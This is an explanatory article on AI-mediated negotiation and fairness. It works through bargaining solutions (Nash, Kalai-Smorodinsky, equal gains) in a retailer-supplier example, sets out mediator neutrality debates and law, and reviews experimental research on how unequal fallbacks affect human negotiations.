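# Can AI mediators find integrative agreements without favoring the stronger party?

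## What negotiation, mediation and integrative agreements are

Negotiation is a discussion in which parties who want different things look for terms they will all accept. In mediation, a neutral third party helps them look but cannot decide for them. An AI mediator is an AI system that fills this role for all the parties without representing any of them. Because it can question each side in private, it may find trades that neither side would find alone. Such trades can leave everyone better off, but not necessarily by the same amount. A more powerful party may get most of the benefit, even if the mediator treats both sides politely and alike.

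### Fallbacks, gains and trades

In a simple example, a large retailer negotiates with a small supplier over delivery and speed of payment. The retailer wants flexible delivery, so that it can change dates and quantities at short notice, while the supplier prefers a fixed schedule. The supplier wants its invoices paid quickly, while the retailer prefers to hold on to its cash. Points express how much each side cares about each issue. For the retailer, getting its way completely is worth 70 points on delivery and 30 on speed of payment. For the supplier, it is worth 30 points on delivery and 70 on speed of payment. The parties can divide either issue in any proportion, and a party that gets half its way on an issue scores half the points.

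If the talks fail, the retailer turns to other suppliers and ends up with 50 points. The supplier has few other customers and ends up with 10. A party's fallback is what it gets without an agreement, and negotiation researchers call its best option in that case the "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", or BATNA. The retailer is the stronger party here because it has the better fallback. Power can also come from skill, information, rank or numbers, which are harder to score. A party's gain is its payoff from the agreement minus its fallback.

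The obvious compromise is to split both issues evenly. The retailer then scores 35 on delivery and 15 on payment, and the supplier scores 15 and 35, so each has 50. Although their scores are equal, the supplier gains 40 from the deal and the retailer gains nothing, since it could have had 50 without signing.

If the supplier now concedes a tenth of the delivery issue, it loses 3 points and the retailer gains 7. If the retailer concedes a tenth of the payment issue in return, it loses 3 points and the supplier gains 7. Each pair of concessions gives each side a net gain of 4 points. After five pairs, the retailer has all the flexibility it wanted, the supplier gets its money as fast as it wanted, and each has 70 points. Researchers call this logrolling, after legislators' practice of trading votes on one bill for votes on another. It works only because the two sides weigh the issues differently.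 If both had valued each issue at 50 points, every division would have added up to 100 and no swap would have helped both sides.

The standard terms come from labor relations. In *A Behavioral Theory of Labor Negotiations*, first published in 1965, Walton and McKersie (1991) used "distributive bargaining" for competitive behavior that aims to influence how limited resources are divided, and "integrative bargaining" for problem-solving that increases the parties' joint gain. Walsh writes in *A classic negotiation framework, still applicable after 50 years* that in distributive bargaining one side's gain is necessarily the other's loss. McKersie told Walsh that integrative bargaining is "where you come up with innovative ideas to bridge the gap".

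*From the Negotiating Arena to Conflict Management* (Lipsky, Seeber and Avgar, 2015) argues that Walton and McKersie meant this distinction as a spectrum, without judging either kind of bargaining good or bad, and that hardly any real negotiation sits wholly at one end. Similarly, *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) says that most negotiations involve both how much surplus an agreement generates and how the parties divide it. The retailer and the supplier cooperate to discover that a swap is possible, but they disagree on how far to carry it, because each would like to get everything it wants and hold back some of what it gives.

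The move from 50 and 50 to 70 and 70 is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. It also raises joint gains, the sum of what the parties get from the agreement, from 100 to 140. Despite the name, joint gains are not measured relative to the parties' fallbacks. An integrative agreement is one that raises joint gains by using differences in what the parties value.

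A change can raise joint gains without being a Pareto improvement. Suppose the retailer has pushed through a deal that gives it everything on delivery and half of the payment issue, worth 85 points to the retailer and 35 to the supplier. Moving to 70 points each would add 20 to the total, but the retailer would lose 15 and could refuse. No Pareto improvement on the original deal exists. Measuring joint gains also requires a common scale. In a laboratory, researchers supply one by assigning points to each outcome, but in a real supply contract nobody can say whether a point for the retailer equals a point for the supplier.

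Negotiators often miss trades of this kind, partly because, as Yang and Nyarko note, a party that reveals its priorities bears all the risk of being exploited. A trusted third party can help them find these trades.

### What a mediator may and may not do

In the model law on commercial mediation from UNCITRAL (2018), the United Nations commission on trade law, mediation is a process in which parties ask "a third person or persons" to help them reach an amicable settlement. The model law is a template that states can turn into legislation, and its definition leaves open whether software could count as a "person". The mediator has no authority to impose a settlement. This matters less than it might seem, because a party can refuse a bad proposal, but any agreement it concludes is binding and enforceable.

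Within that limit, the mediator may propose a settlement at any stage and may meet the parties together or separately. Practitioners call a private meeting with one party a caucus. By default, the mediator may tell the other side the substance of what a party discloses in caucus, and must withhold it only if the party disclosed it on condition of confidentiality. So if a supplier admits in caucus that it is desperate for cash but forgets to set that condition, the mediator may tell the retailer.

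The model law also requires the mediator to seek to treat the parties fairly, the only rule on the conduct of a mediation that the parties cannot agree to waive. UNCITRAL (2021) explains in its *Notes on Mediation*, a practical guide, that fair treatment need not be identical, since a mediator may need to spend more time with one party than with the other. Mediators should normally have no interest in the dispute or its outcome, and must disclose anything likely to raise justifiable doubts about their impartiality. A court may decline to enforce a settlement if the mediator hid such information from a party who would not have signed had they known it. Because none of these duties prescribes how the parties should divide the benefits of a deal, an impartial mediator could still preside over a very one-sided settlement.

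Mediators differ in how far they push terms. Riskin (1996), in *Understanding Mediators' Orientations, Strategies, and Techniques*, drew up a grid for classifying them, and the profession now commonly uses one of its dimensions, facilitative versus evaluative. A facilitative mediator helps the parties conduct their own negotiation and stays neutral about the outcome. An evaluative mediator, as defined in a law firm's guide, *A Mediator's Style Can Make a Difference*, offers an opinion of the case or of a party's position, suggests an outcome, or predicts what a court would do. With the retailer and the supplier, a facilitative mediator might ask each of them which issue matters more and wait for them to notice the swap. An evaluative mediator might propose the swap, or warn the supplier that it would probably lose a lawsuit over late payment.

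Some in the profession do not accept the second style as mediation. *Mapping Mediation* (1998), a reply to Riskin's grid, acknowledges that many mediators evaluate and that mixing the styles can sometimes be useful, but argues that a neutral's evaluation should not be called mediation. Lande (2021), in *We Should Replace Mediation Models with a Unified Conceptual Framework*, finds the labels misleading and points out that Riskin has also criticized the framework. UNCITRAL's model law lets mediators propose terms at any stage, while its later guide has them recommend terms if the parties ask.

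"Evaluative" mediation can mean proposing a trade or predicting a court's decision, and an AI mediator could do the first without ever doing the second. Proposing a trade requires knowing what each party wants. Predicting a court's decision means judging what happens without a deal, which in a legal dispute means judging the parties' fallbacks. A mediator who tells the supplier that it would lose in court is saying that the supplier's fallback is poor, and a supplier that believes this will probably settle for less.

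### Arbitrators, advisers and agents

An arbitrator is also a third party, but hears the case and then imposes a decision. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the model law bars a mediator from arbitrating the same dispute. One likely reason is that few people would confide their weak points to someone who may later rule against them.

A mediator works for all parties, but people confuse mediation with roles that serve only one. MIT Sloan's *4 seats AI can occupy at the negotiating table* (2026) reports a scheme by the negotiation scholars Jared Curhan and Jonathan Gratch that gives AI four possible positions. It can be in front of a party, negotiating for it; beside it, coaching it; behind it, supporting its team; or between the parties, mediating.

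*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) divides one-sided help into three kinds, according to who takes the initiative. An "Advisor" proposes a move and the human decides. A "Coach" criticizes moves the human proposes. A "Delegate" acts on the human's behalf without asking. In the experiment, 243 people in groups of three traded colored chips that each player valued differently. They played three games, with a different kind of help in each. On every turn one player offered a swap and the other two privately accepted or declined it. The same language model provided all three kinds of help. Participants liked the Advisor best (44 percent, against 19 percent for the Delegate), but only access to the Delegate significantly raised the total value that groups created. With an Advisor or a Coach, players often changed or ignored the model's suggestions and went back to the kinds of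 trades people make unaided. The game is stylized, as the researchers stress, but the result suggests that an AI system's usefulness in a negotiation can't be judged by the quality of its proposals alone, because people also have to act on them. An AI mediator faces the same difficulty, since it can only propose.

A Delegate is an AI agent that negotiates for one side only. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) had such agents negotiate with each other more than 120,000 times, using instructions written by entrants in an international competition. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has been asking law firms how an agent can be loyal to its client without disregarding the other side's interests, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Colliander (2026) in *AI ska förhandla din lön*. But even a considerate agent has a client. If the retailer's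 agent discovers that the supplier is short of cash, its loyalty to the retailer gives it a reason to use that fact.

Researchers have tried AI mediators at several points in a negotiation. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes one that prepares each party privately before the mediation begins. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) compares one with human mediators during the dispute. The system that Yang and Nyarko tested comes in after the parties have struck a deal. It interviews each party in confidence and proposes a replacement deal, which takes effect only if both accept it. Negotiation researchers call such a replacement a post-settlement settlement.

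### The size of the total and its division

Full trading, which gives each side 70 points, is only one of the deals open to the retailer and the supplier. If the supplier gives the retailer complete flexibility on delivery but gets only four fifths of what it wanted on payment, the retailer has 76 points and the supplier 56. If the retailer instead gives way completely on payment but gets only four fifths of the flexibility it wanted, the retailer has 56 points and the supplier 76.

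| Outcome | Retailer's payoff (gain) | Supplier's payoff (gain) | Joint gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 50 (0) | 10 (0) | none |
| Both issues split in half | 50 (0) | 50 (40) | 100 |
| Full trade | 70 (20) | 70 (60) | 140 |
| Trade, retailer holds back a fifth on payment | 76 (26) | 56 (46) | 132 |
| Trade, supplier holds back a fifth on delivery | 56 (6) | 76 (66) | 132 |

Both partial trades are Pareto improvements on splitting the issues in half, and both add 32 points to the total. The retailer gets 26 of those points in one trade, and the supplier gets 26 in the other. (Which party a division favors depends on the rule for dividing gains and on whether one counts from the half-and-half split or from the fallbacks.) An experimenter who recorded only joint gains would score the two deals the same. Recording whether both parties accepted would not distinguish them either, since both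 have reason to accept either deal. To find out who benefits when a mediator enlarges the total, the experimenter would also need to measure each side's payoff and fallback.

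## What counts as favoring the stronger party

An agreement is efficient, or Pareto optimal, if no change to it would help one party without hurting the other. The full trade between the retailer and the supplier, at 70 points each, is efficient, but so are many other deals. Suppose the supplier then concedes some of the payment issue as well. For each tenth it concedes, the supplier loses 7 points and the retailer gains 3. The retailer can't sensibly compensate the supplier by returning flexibility on delivery, because the retailer would lose 7 points for every 3 the supplier regained. The total shrinks as the supplier concedes more, but at no stage could both sides do better. The same is true if the retailer starts conceding delivery instead.

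Only the fallbacks limit this range. The retailer will not accept less than 50 points, which limits the supplier to about 78.6. The supplier will not accept less than 10, which limits the retailer to about 95.7. A mediator who promises only to find an efficient agreement could therefore give nearly all of the benefit to either side.

### Three rules for dividing the gains

Economists have proposed several rules for picking one deal out of such a range, and the best known is John Nash's. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, imagined two highly rational people, equal in bargaining skill, who know each other's preferences, and set out conditions that a solution should meet. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, states them as four axioms:

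- Pareto optimality: the chosen deal is efficient.
- Symmetry: if the two parties' positions are interchangeable, they do equally well.
- Scale invariance: changing the units or the zero point of one party's scores does not change the deal.
- Contraction independence: if some of the deals that the parties did not choose become unavailable, the chosen deal stands.

Nash proved that only one rule satisfies all of them, which is to choose the deal that maximizes the product of the two gains. If r is the retailer's payoff and s is the supplier's, that product is (r − 50) × (s − 10).

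To find this deal, let t be the fraction of the payment issue that the retailer wins on top of full flexibility on delivery. Then r = 70 + 30t and s = 70 − 70t, and the product of the gains is (20 + 30t)(60 − 70t), or 1200 + 400t − 2100t². This peaks at t = 2/21, a little under a tenth. The retailer gets about 72.9 points and the supplier about 63.3. (If the retailer concedes delivery instead, the product only falls.)

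The proof shows why the product matters. It starts from the deal with the largest product and rescales each party's points so that its gain there counts as 1, which scale invariance allows. In these units no available deal has gains that add up to more than 2, since otherwise a mixture of that deal and the first one would have a larger product. The proof then adds imaginary deals to form a larger, symmetrical set in which the gains still never add up to more than 2. Symmetry and efficiency require the parties to choose a gain of 1 each from this set. That deal is also available in the real set, so contraction independence requires the same choice when the imaginary deals are removed. In the retailer and supplier example, if the supplier conceded another tenth of the payment issue at the Nash deal, the retailer's gain would rise by about 13 percent and the supplier's would fall by about 13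 percent.

Contraction independence is the controversial axiom. Suppose a new law on prompt payment stops the retailer from winning more than a sixth of the payment issue, so it can no longer get more than 75 points from any deal. The Nash deal is still available, so it stays the same. But one could argue that the retailer should now expect less, because it has lost the deals that were best for it.

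In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) used different axioms to derive a different rule, under which each party's gain is proportional to its best possible gain. A party's best possible gain is what it would gain if the other side got only its fallback. This is about 45.7 points for the retailer and 68.6 for the supplier, a ratio of two to three. Setting the retailer's gain, 20 + 30t, equal to two thirds of the supplier's, 60 − 70t, gives t of about 0.26, so the retailer gets 77.8 points and the supplier 51.7. Each gets about 61 percent of its best possible gain. Under the prompt-payment law, the retailer's best possible gain would drop to 25, and the deal would give the retailer about 71 points and the supplier about 67.6.

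The third rule is to give both sides the same gain. Here 20 + 30t must equal 60 − 70t, so t is 0.4, and the retailer gets 82 points and the supplier 42. The rule is a special case of the proportional solutions in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (Kalai, 1977), which fix the ratio between the parties' gains in advance. *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games* (Samet and Kalai, 1985) extended the idea to larger groups, on the principle that people who cooperate should get equal compensation. For groups drafting a shared statement, theorists also use standards such as the proportional veto core, which lets a minority block options in proportion to its size.

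The last column below shows the weaker party's share, which is the supplier's gain divided by the sum of both gains.

| Standard | Retailer's payoff (gain) | Supplier's payoff (gain) | Sum of both payoffs | Weaker party's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total, also equal payoffs | 70 (20) | 70 (60) | 140 | 75% |
| Nash | 72.9 (22.9) | 63.3 (53.3) | 136.2 | 70% |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 77.8 (27.8) | 51.7 (41.7) | 129.6 | 60% |
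| Equal gains | 82 (32) | 42 (32) | 124 | 50% |

The equal-gains standard gives the supplier the fewest points, though it may sound the most egalitarian. The supplier starts 40 points behind, and equal gains leave that gap unchanged.

The outcome depends on the starting point as well as the standard. If the two companies had already signed the half-and-half deal, worth 50 points to each, both would fall back on that deal if talks failed. Their positions would then be symmetric, and every standard in the table would give each company 70 points.

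### Which rules compare points between people

Suppose a researcher scores the supplier on a scale three times as large, so that its fallback is worth 30 and getting everything it wants is worth 300. The supplier's preferences have not changed. The Nash deal stays the same because every product of gains triples, so the same deal still has the largest product. The Kalai-Smorodinsky deal also stays the same, because the supplier's gain and its best possible gain both triple, leaving their ratio unchanged.

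The other two standards now pick different deals. Equal gains gives the supplier less, about 23.3 of its old points against the retailer's 90, because the supplier now appears to gain a lot from every concession. Maximizing the total gives the supplier more, because each of its old points now counts for more. The largest total that both sides would accept gives the supplier 78.6 of its old points and the retailer 50, which is no better than the retailer's fallback. Both standards depend on how a point for one party compares with a point for the other. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules do not, though they do require information about how strongly each party feels about each issue and about having no deal. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake* quotes an economics textbook that makes the same point about the Nash solution.

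This is a practical advantage for a mediator in real negotiations, where the parties' points have no common scale. Money sometimes provides one. Nash showed that when money is a good measure of what both parties want, and they can pay each other, his solution gives them the same money profit. If the retailer and the supplier could trade points for cash at the same rate, under all three rules they would make the full trade and the supplier would then pay the retailer the equivalent of 20 points, leaving the retailer with 90 and the supplier with 50.

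### Whether fallbacks build power into the result

The retailer and the supplier are in symmetric positions except for their fallbacks. If their fallbacks were equal, all three rules would give them 70 points each. So the retailer's extra points, which range from 2.9 under Nash to 12 under equal gains, come entirely from having other suppliers to turn to.

Some theorists consider it a virtue for a party's payoff to rise when its fallback improves. Lahiri (1988), in *Monotonicity with Respect to the Disagreement Point*, proposed a solution with this property, "in agreement with intuition". The property is hard to fault as a prediction of what bargainers will do, but a mediator's advice needs a further argument, because a good fallback may come from hard work, luck or dominating a market, and the formulas treat all of these alike. Kıbrıs notes that critics have objected to the theory giving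 the same solution to any two negotiations with the same possible payoffs and fallbacks, however else they differ.

Nash called his solution a "fair bargain", meaning one that two equally skilled and rational people could expect to reach. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950) derives solutions both from axioms and from a model of the negotiation. Kıbrıs notes that any such rule can be read as a description of what bargainers will do or as a prescription, much like an arbitrator's. A mediator who uses the formula can easily confuse the two. Telling the parties that they would probably have reached an agreement anyway is a weaker recommendation than telling them that it is fair. It is weaker still if the parties are not equally skilled, in which case a variant of the Nash rule gives more weight to the better bargainer's gain.

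Fallbacks always limit what a mediator can do for the weaker party, but within that limit, using them to divide the gains is a choice. The usual reply is that a mediator has no choice, because either party can refuse to sign. The retailer can veto any deal that gives it less than 50 points, but that still allows 70 points each, or even 56 for the retailer and 76 for the supplier. The veto gives no reason why points above the minimum should also depend on the fallbacks. A higher fallback would tighten the limit. If the retailer's were 75, the equal split would be impossible, and the supplier could get at most 58.3 points from any mediator. Using fallbacks to divide the gains also gives both sides a reason to exaggerate their own.

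### Meanings of neutrality

People who call a mediator neutral may mean that the mediator treats both sides alike during the process. *Neutrality and satisfaction in the mediation session* (2019), a survey of parties and mediators from 35 community mediation sessions, calls this "symmetry". A mediator could treat the retailer and the supplier alike in this sense and still bring them to any of the deals in the table.

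Stulberg (2012), in *Must a Mediator Be Neutral?*, considers equal treatment insufficient. He defines an impartial mediator as one who applies the same rules to everyone in the same situation, and a neutral mediator as one who also has no preference about the outcome. He imagines a tenant who withholds rent because the landlord painted her walls white instead of the dark blue she says they agreed on. A mediator who tells her that she has no legal case and must pay is impartial, since any other tenant would hear the same, but is not neutral. A neutral mediator might have helped them find an agreement in which the tenant paints the apartment herself and later pays to have it repainted, and the landlord drops the claim for back rent. If the apartment had no heat or hot water, insisting on the law would help the tenant instead, so applying a rule impartially can favor either side, depending on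 the rule. By Stulberg's definition, a mediator who steered every dispute toward the Nash solution would be impartial but not neutral.

A mediator with no preferred outcome usually leaves the balance of power as it is. In *The Theory and Practice of Mediation* (Stulberg, 1981), the mediator is an "agent of reality" who tells a party when its aims are out of reach. In Stulberg's example, a union wants five more vacation days and the employer wants longer working hours. In a caucus, the mediator warns the union that the employer will concede little on vacations and suggests that it focus on getting the day after Thanksgiving off, with the time made up later. The mediator doesn't call either side right or wrong, but bases the advice on what the employer is willing to concede. If the employer is the stronger party, the advice therefore reflects its greater power.

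Others want the mediator to correct the imbalance, either by helping the weaker party negotiate or by seeking better terms for it. In *Core Values of Dispute Resolution* (Mayer, Stulberg and colleagues, 2012), a panel discussion, the mediator Bernard Mayer described a study of child protection cases in Alaska, where families face social workers and lawyers who all know one another. Randomly chosen families spent up to three hours with the mediator before the session. These families had better discussions, reached richer and longer-lasting agreements, and were more satisfied. Mayer did not report whether the terms were better for the families. Preparing only one side departs from strictly equal treatment, so people who object to this practice and people who welcome it may both be appealing to neutrality.

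### The dispute between Susskind and Stulberg

A well-known exchange in the *Vermont Law Review* concerned whether mediators should answer for the terms of a deal. Susskind (1981), in *Environmental Mediation and the Accountability Problem*, argued that environmental mediators should accept responsibility for making agreements as fair and stable as possible. Susskind, a planning professor at MIT, was writing about disputes over dams, power plants and land use, where a deal can harm neighbors and future generations who have no part in the negotiation.

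Susskind's best argument also applies to two companies whose deal affects nobody else. He wrote that a powerful party sometimes holds out for what it wants while the others realize that they can take a small gain or get nothing. Everyone signs, "but with unequal degrees of enthusiasm". Their signatures show that each party prefers the deal to its fallback, but not that the deal is fair, since the supplier would also sign at 11 points if the only alternative were 10. This matters in practice, Susskind added, because weaker parties who see such results may refuse to negotiate next time. He thought a mediator might have to build up a party's negotiating abilities, and should probably stay out of a dispute in which power is so unequal that a mutually acceptable agreement is unlikely.

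Stulberg, replying in the same issue, argued that this would destroy what makes mediation work. Parties tell a neutral mediator their priorities and the trades they would accept because someone with no stake in the outcome and no power to insist on one can't hurt them. Once the mediator has a preferred result, each party must calculate what to disclose, as it does with its opponent. His example was one of Susskind's own cases, a conflict over the Foothills water project near Denver, mediated by a congressman who had already publicly backed one party's position. Stulberg suggested that the parties might well have hidden from the congressman some of the alternatives they could accept.

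This objection is serious for an integrative agreement, which depends on somebody learning both sides' priorities. If the retailer hides its priorities because it suspects that the mediator wants to help the supplier, the two sides may end up splitting both issues in half. The supplier would then be 20 points worse off because of the mediator's concern for it.

However, Stulberg's claim about disclosure is a prediction that neither article tested. Susskind's cases are some evidence against the strongest version of it. He described three environmental disputes in which the mediators had their own views about what the agreements should contain and "were not neutral in the usual sense". The mediators still found items to trade and package, and all three disputes ended in agreement. But Susskind suspected that at least one of the agreements had not maximized joint gains, and nobody knows what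 the parties would have told a more neutral mediator.

Stulberg also asked who had authorized the mediator to secure the best outcome. He argued that a mediator can't know what absent people would have wanted, and that one who blocks a deal the parties accept is acting as a "social conscience" or a philosopher-king. He did think a mediator could refuse to help with some deals. If the parties agree to hire on racial lines, for example, the mediator should ask them whether the deal is legal, whether it will survive public scrutiny and whether it really serves their interests, and may then withdraw. But he saw withdrawing as the mediator's own moral decision, made outside the role.

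In his later article, Stulberg went further and argued that a good enough process makes its results just. Among other things, the process must involve people who can choose freely and have adequate information, keep them from signing away fundamental freedoms, and let those affected take part. These requirements answer some of Susskind's worries, particularly about people who are absent or uninformed, but they do little for a competent, well-informed supplier with hardly any other customers. Stulberg acknowledged in a footnote that a power difference might let one party refuse to discuss a topic the other wants to raise, and called that an important challenge, "but not a justice one". Susskind's point about small gains is strongest against this view, because a party can understand its situation perfectly and still have no good options.

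Susskind and Stulberg were closer in their views when they met again on the 2011 panel. Susskind said that a mediator must remain impartial but should be prepared to say what a good outcome is, which he defined as one that the parties see as fair and that is efficient, stable and wise. He would pursue it by asking leading questions and suggesting options, and he could think of no way to insist on it except to leave. Stulberg accepted the first three qualities but rejected "wise" because it brings in a standard from outside the process. Susskind has since defended neutrality himself, calling it "central to the value we add" in a passage quoted by the Kluwer Mediation Blog (2018). The term is still not much clearer, and *Neutrality in 2020*, a later reply to Stulberg, questions whether mediators today understand it as he did.

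### Declaring a standard

A mediator that proposes the Kalai-Smorodinsky deal, with 77.8 points for the retailer and 51.7 for the supplier, favors the retailer if the benchmark is the Nash solution and the supplier if the benchmark is equal gains. A critic who knows both payoffs and both fallbacks can calculate that the weaker party's share is 60 percent, but can't say whether the mediator is biased without deciding what the share should have been.

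Mediators therefore need to declare a standard first, and this requirement has more support than any particular standard. Susskind suggested in 1981 that mediators could be required to disclose their views on protecting underrepresented groups and on maximizing joint gains. Mayer told the panel that neutrality was not a meaningful concept to him because mediators inevitably affect outcomes, and he asked mediators to be transparent about their intentions and responsibilities. Even Stulberg saw nothing wrong with an intervenor who announces at the start that any deal must meet certain conditions, as long as the parties agree to go ahead, though he denied that this was mediation.

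The standard could concern the process alone, as Stulberg would prefer. Then a mediator who gave the retailer more help than the supplier would be biased, but one who treated them alike would not be, even if they agreed to a deal worth 95 points to one party and 11 to the other. For an AI mediator that proposes terms, "fair" is too vague to be a standard, since every deal in the table is fair by some rule. "Maximize joint gains" is precise, but as the rescaled example showed, it can leave one party with no gain.

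## How unequal power affects human negotiations

People who negotiate without a mediator often miss trades that would benefit both sides, even when they have equal power. When power is unequal, experimenters mostly agree that the side with the better alternative if talks fail gets a larger share of the joint gains. They disagree about whether inequality changes the size of those gains. Some have found that it increases them, some that it reduces them, and some that it makes no difference.

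### Why negotiators miss trades

Thompson and Hastie found in *Social perception in negotiation* (1990) that most people enter a negotiation expecting the other side's interests to be completely opposed to their own. A retailer who cares more about delivery than payment would assume that the supplier does too, and so see no point in trading one for the other. Most negotiators who corrected this assumption did so within the first few minutes of talking, and those who corrected it early earned more than those who corrected it late.

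Negotiators can even miss an outcome that both prefer and that requires no trade. Suppose the retailer and the supplier would each rather sign for two years than for one. If each assumes the other wants the shorter contract, they may compromise on eighteen months. *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making* (Thompson and Hrebec, 1996) reviewed 32 experiments on such agreements. According to Yang and Nyarko's summary, the parties failed to get an outcome they both wanted in about one in five agreements. Researchers build shared preferences into these tasks, so this figure doesn't estimate how often this happens in real contracts. Some people settled for the worse outcome even though they realized their interests were compatible. Thompson and Hastie found that missing a shared preference and missing a possible trade were unrelated errors, so a person who avoids one may still make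 the other.

Exchanging information can raise joint gains, while purely competitive tactics tend to lower them (Pruitt and Lewis, 1975, cited by Yang and Nyarko). A meta-analysis of 3,899 negotiations by Brett, Ramirez-Marin and Galoni (2021) also used negotiators' strategies to predict joint gains, with similar results whether researchers coded transcripts or asked the negotiators how they had behaved. But knowing each other's priorities may not be enough. The swap is easy to see with two issues, but with ten issues and several possible terms for each, finding a good package takes a deliberate search, which Yang and Nyarko think can be too complex for most negotiators.

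### What a better fallback is worth

In *Alternatives to Having a BATNA in Dyadic Negotiation*, Brett, Pinkley and Jackofsky (1996) report that negotiators with a fallback deal earn more, and take a larger percentage of the pair's total, than negotiators without one. They suspected that a fallback deal works partly by giving a negotiator a specific goal and more confidence, so they tested the deal, the goal and confidence separately and together. Six of the eight combinations raised a negotiator's own outcome. A fallback deal combined with either a goal or confidence also raised the negotiator's percentage of the total, but more of those negotiations ended without agreement.

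*Market Alternatives, 3rd-Party Intervention, and Third-Party Informedness in Negotiation* similarly reports that pairs of buyers and sellers with unequal fallbacks divided their profits more unevenly than pairs with equal ones. The pairs negotiated a transfer price, the price one part of a company charges another, and each negotiator had either no fallback or one of low, medium or high value.

A lease negotiation shows how much the stronger party's advantage can vary. Van den Abbeele, Roodhooft and Warlop (2008), in *The effect of cost information on buyer–supplier negotiations in different power settings*, had 104 pairs of management students bargain by computer over a set of machines. Every euro the buyer saved on price was a euro the supplier lost. The other two issues, maintenance and spare parts, allowed a trade because the supplier was better placed to handle the first and the buyer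 the second.

The supplier could always earn €1,000 elsewhere. Some buyers could too, while others would get nothing without a deal. Neither side knew the other's fallback. The researchers also varied how well the buyers understood their own position. Some had a table giving every cost in euros. Others had only a rough idea of what they would have to pay for, and knew that price mattered most to them, then maintenance, then spare parts. The table below gives average profits in euros, with each side's gain over its fallback in brackets. The averages include the few pairs that ended without a deal.

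| Buyer's fallback | Buyer's cost information | Buyer's profit (gain) | Supplier's profit (gain) | Joint gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Detailed | 1,148 (148) | 1,188 (188) | 2,337 |
| None | Detailed | 1,008 (1,008) | 1,438 (438) | 2,446 |
| 1,000 | Rough | 698 (−302) | 1,421 (421) | 2,119 |
| None | Rough | 182 (182) | 1,882 (882) | 2,064 |

Among buyers with rough information, those without a fallback earned €516 less than those with one. Among buyers with detailed information, the difference was €141, which was not statistically significant. Joint gains depended on the information, but the fallback had no detectable effect on them. So in this experiment, power mostly moved money from one side to the other, while information also increased the total.

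The buyer, the weaker party, received about 17 percent of the gains when it had rough information and 70 percent when it had detailed information. The supplier still made the larger profit in the second case because its profit included €1,000 it could have had without the agreement. An equal division of the gains would have given each side €723, so by that standard the well-informed buyers did better than their weak position warranted.

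The buyers might not have done so if the supplier had known they lacked alternatives. The researchers hid this partly because they expected that the supplier would otherwise get virtually all of the profits. Outside a laboratory, a mediator can't count on such a weakness staying hidden.

The third row of the table is the most worrying for anyone who relies on a party's power to refuse. These buyers averaged €698, although they could have had €1,000 by walking away. Without knowing the exact costs, they couldn't tell which deals to refuse. An AI mediator that only checks whether both sides accept would have approved many of these agreements.

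Some of a fallback's effect is psychological. According to *The Psychology of Negotiation Alternatives*, a review, fallbacks influence what negotiators aim for, how confident they feel, how they process information, and what they signal to the other side. *Embracing Complexity*, another review (Boothby, Cooney and Schweitzer, 2023), lists results that would be hard to explain if only a negotiator's real fallback mattered. Imagining an attractive fallback can improve a negotiator's deal, and so can having had one that is no longer available. A negotiator with no fallback sometimes does better than one with a poor fallback, apparently because the poor fallback puts a low figure in the negotiator's mind.

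These findings are another reason to doubt that a mediator must accept whatever division the parties' power produces. If the supplier aims too low and so concedes more than the retailer's fallback requires, a mediator might change that by getting the supplier to think harder about what it could ask for.

### Whether inequality lowers joint gains

*Power and negotiation* (Schaerer, Teo and colleagues, 2020) reviews studies in which negotiators with equal power sometimes create more value than those with unequal power and sometimes create less. The review suggests that the result depends on where the power comes from, how the parties share it and how competitive they are.

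Pinkley, Neale and Bennett (1994), in *The Impact of Alternatives to Settlement in Dyadic Negotiation*, found that pairs with unequal fallbacks reached higher joint gains than equal pairs. According to Wong (2015), in *Knowledge of Opponents' Power in Power-Asymmetric Negotiations*, the fallbacks were worth 4,500 points, 2,200 points or nothing, in a task where meeting halfway on every issue was worth 2,400. Roloff and Dailey (1987) had found the same advantage for unequal pairs. But Wong also cites Mannix and Neale (1993), who gave negotiators power in a different way and found that equal pairs did better. In the transfer-pricing experiment, unequal fallbacks did not raise joint profits, and among Van den Abbeele and colleagues' students they made no significant difference either way.

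The size of the gap may be one reason for the conflict. A very good fallback can raise joint gains simply by ruling out deals that involve no trade. Suppose the retailer's fallback were 90 points instead of 50. If the two companies divided both issues in the same proportion, the retailer would need nine tenths of each, which would leave the supplier with 10 points and no reason to sign. Only deals that traded payment for delivery could benefit both, and all of them would have joint gains above 100. An experimenter who looked only at the agreements might conclude that inequality had made the pair more creative. But the supplier could get at most 23 points, and more pairs might fail to agree.

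Wong raises a similar objection to a follow-up experiment, Pinkley (1995). The stronger side's fallback was worth 4,500 points and the halfway deal was again worth only 2,400, so the stronger negotiators had to find trades to beat their fallback. This objection can't explain all of the earlier study's results, however. In that study, joint gains rose even when one side's fallback was worth nothing and the other's was worth 2,200 points, although both sides could still have accepted the halfway deal. The transfer-pricing experiment, which had four levels of fallback for each side, found no such increase.

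Another possible reason is who knows about the gap. Wong tested this by giving every pair unequal fallbacks and varying only whether the experimenter told neither side, one side or both sides about the other's fallback. In London, 224 students negotiated six issues in a job contract in pairs, one as employer and the other as employee, and were paid according to the points they earned.

Informing only the weaker side raised joint gains but reduced how much that side could claim. Informing the stronger side let it claim more, but lowered joint gains by more than informing the weaker side had raised them. Wong had predicted that informing the stronger side would raise joint gains, based on Pinkley's theory that a good fallback frees a negotiator to look for creative terms. The results fit better with Roloff and Dailey's suggestion that the weaker party is the one under pressure to be creative,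 because it has to offer something better than the stronger side's fallback without giving everything away.

Beliefs about power can do harm even when they are wrong. Boothby and colleagues report that Wolfe and McGinn (2005) found less cooperative deals when negotiators perceived a difference in power, even after accounting for their actual fallbacks. Wong's result also gives mediators a practical reason to be discreet. A mediator who told the retailer how few other customers the supplier has, as UNCITRAL's default rule may allow, would probably reduce both the total value of the deal and the supplier's share of it.

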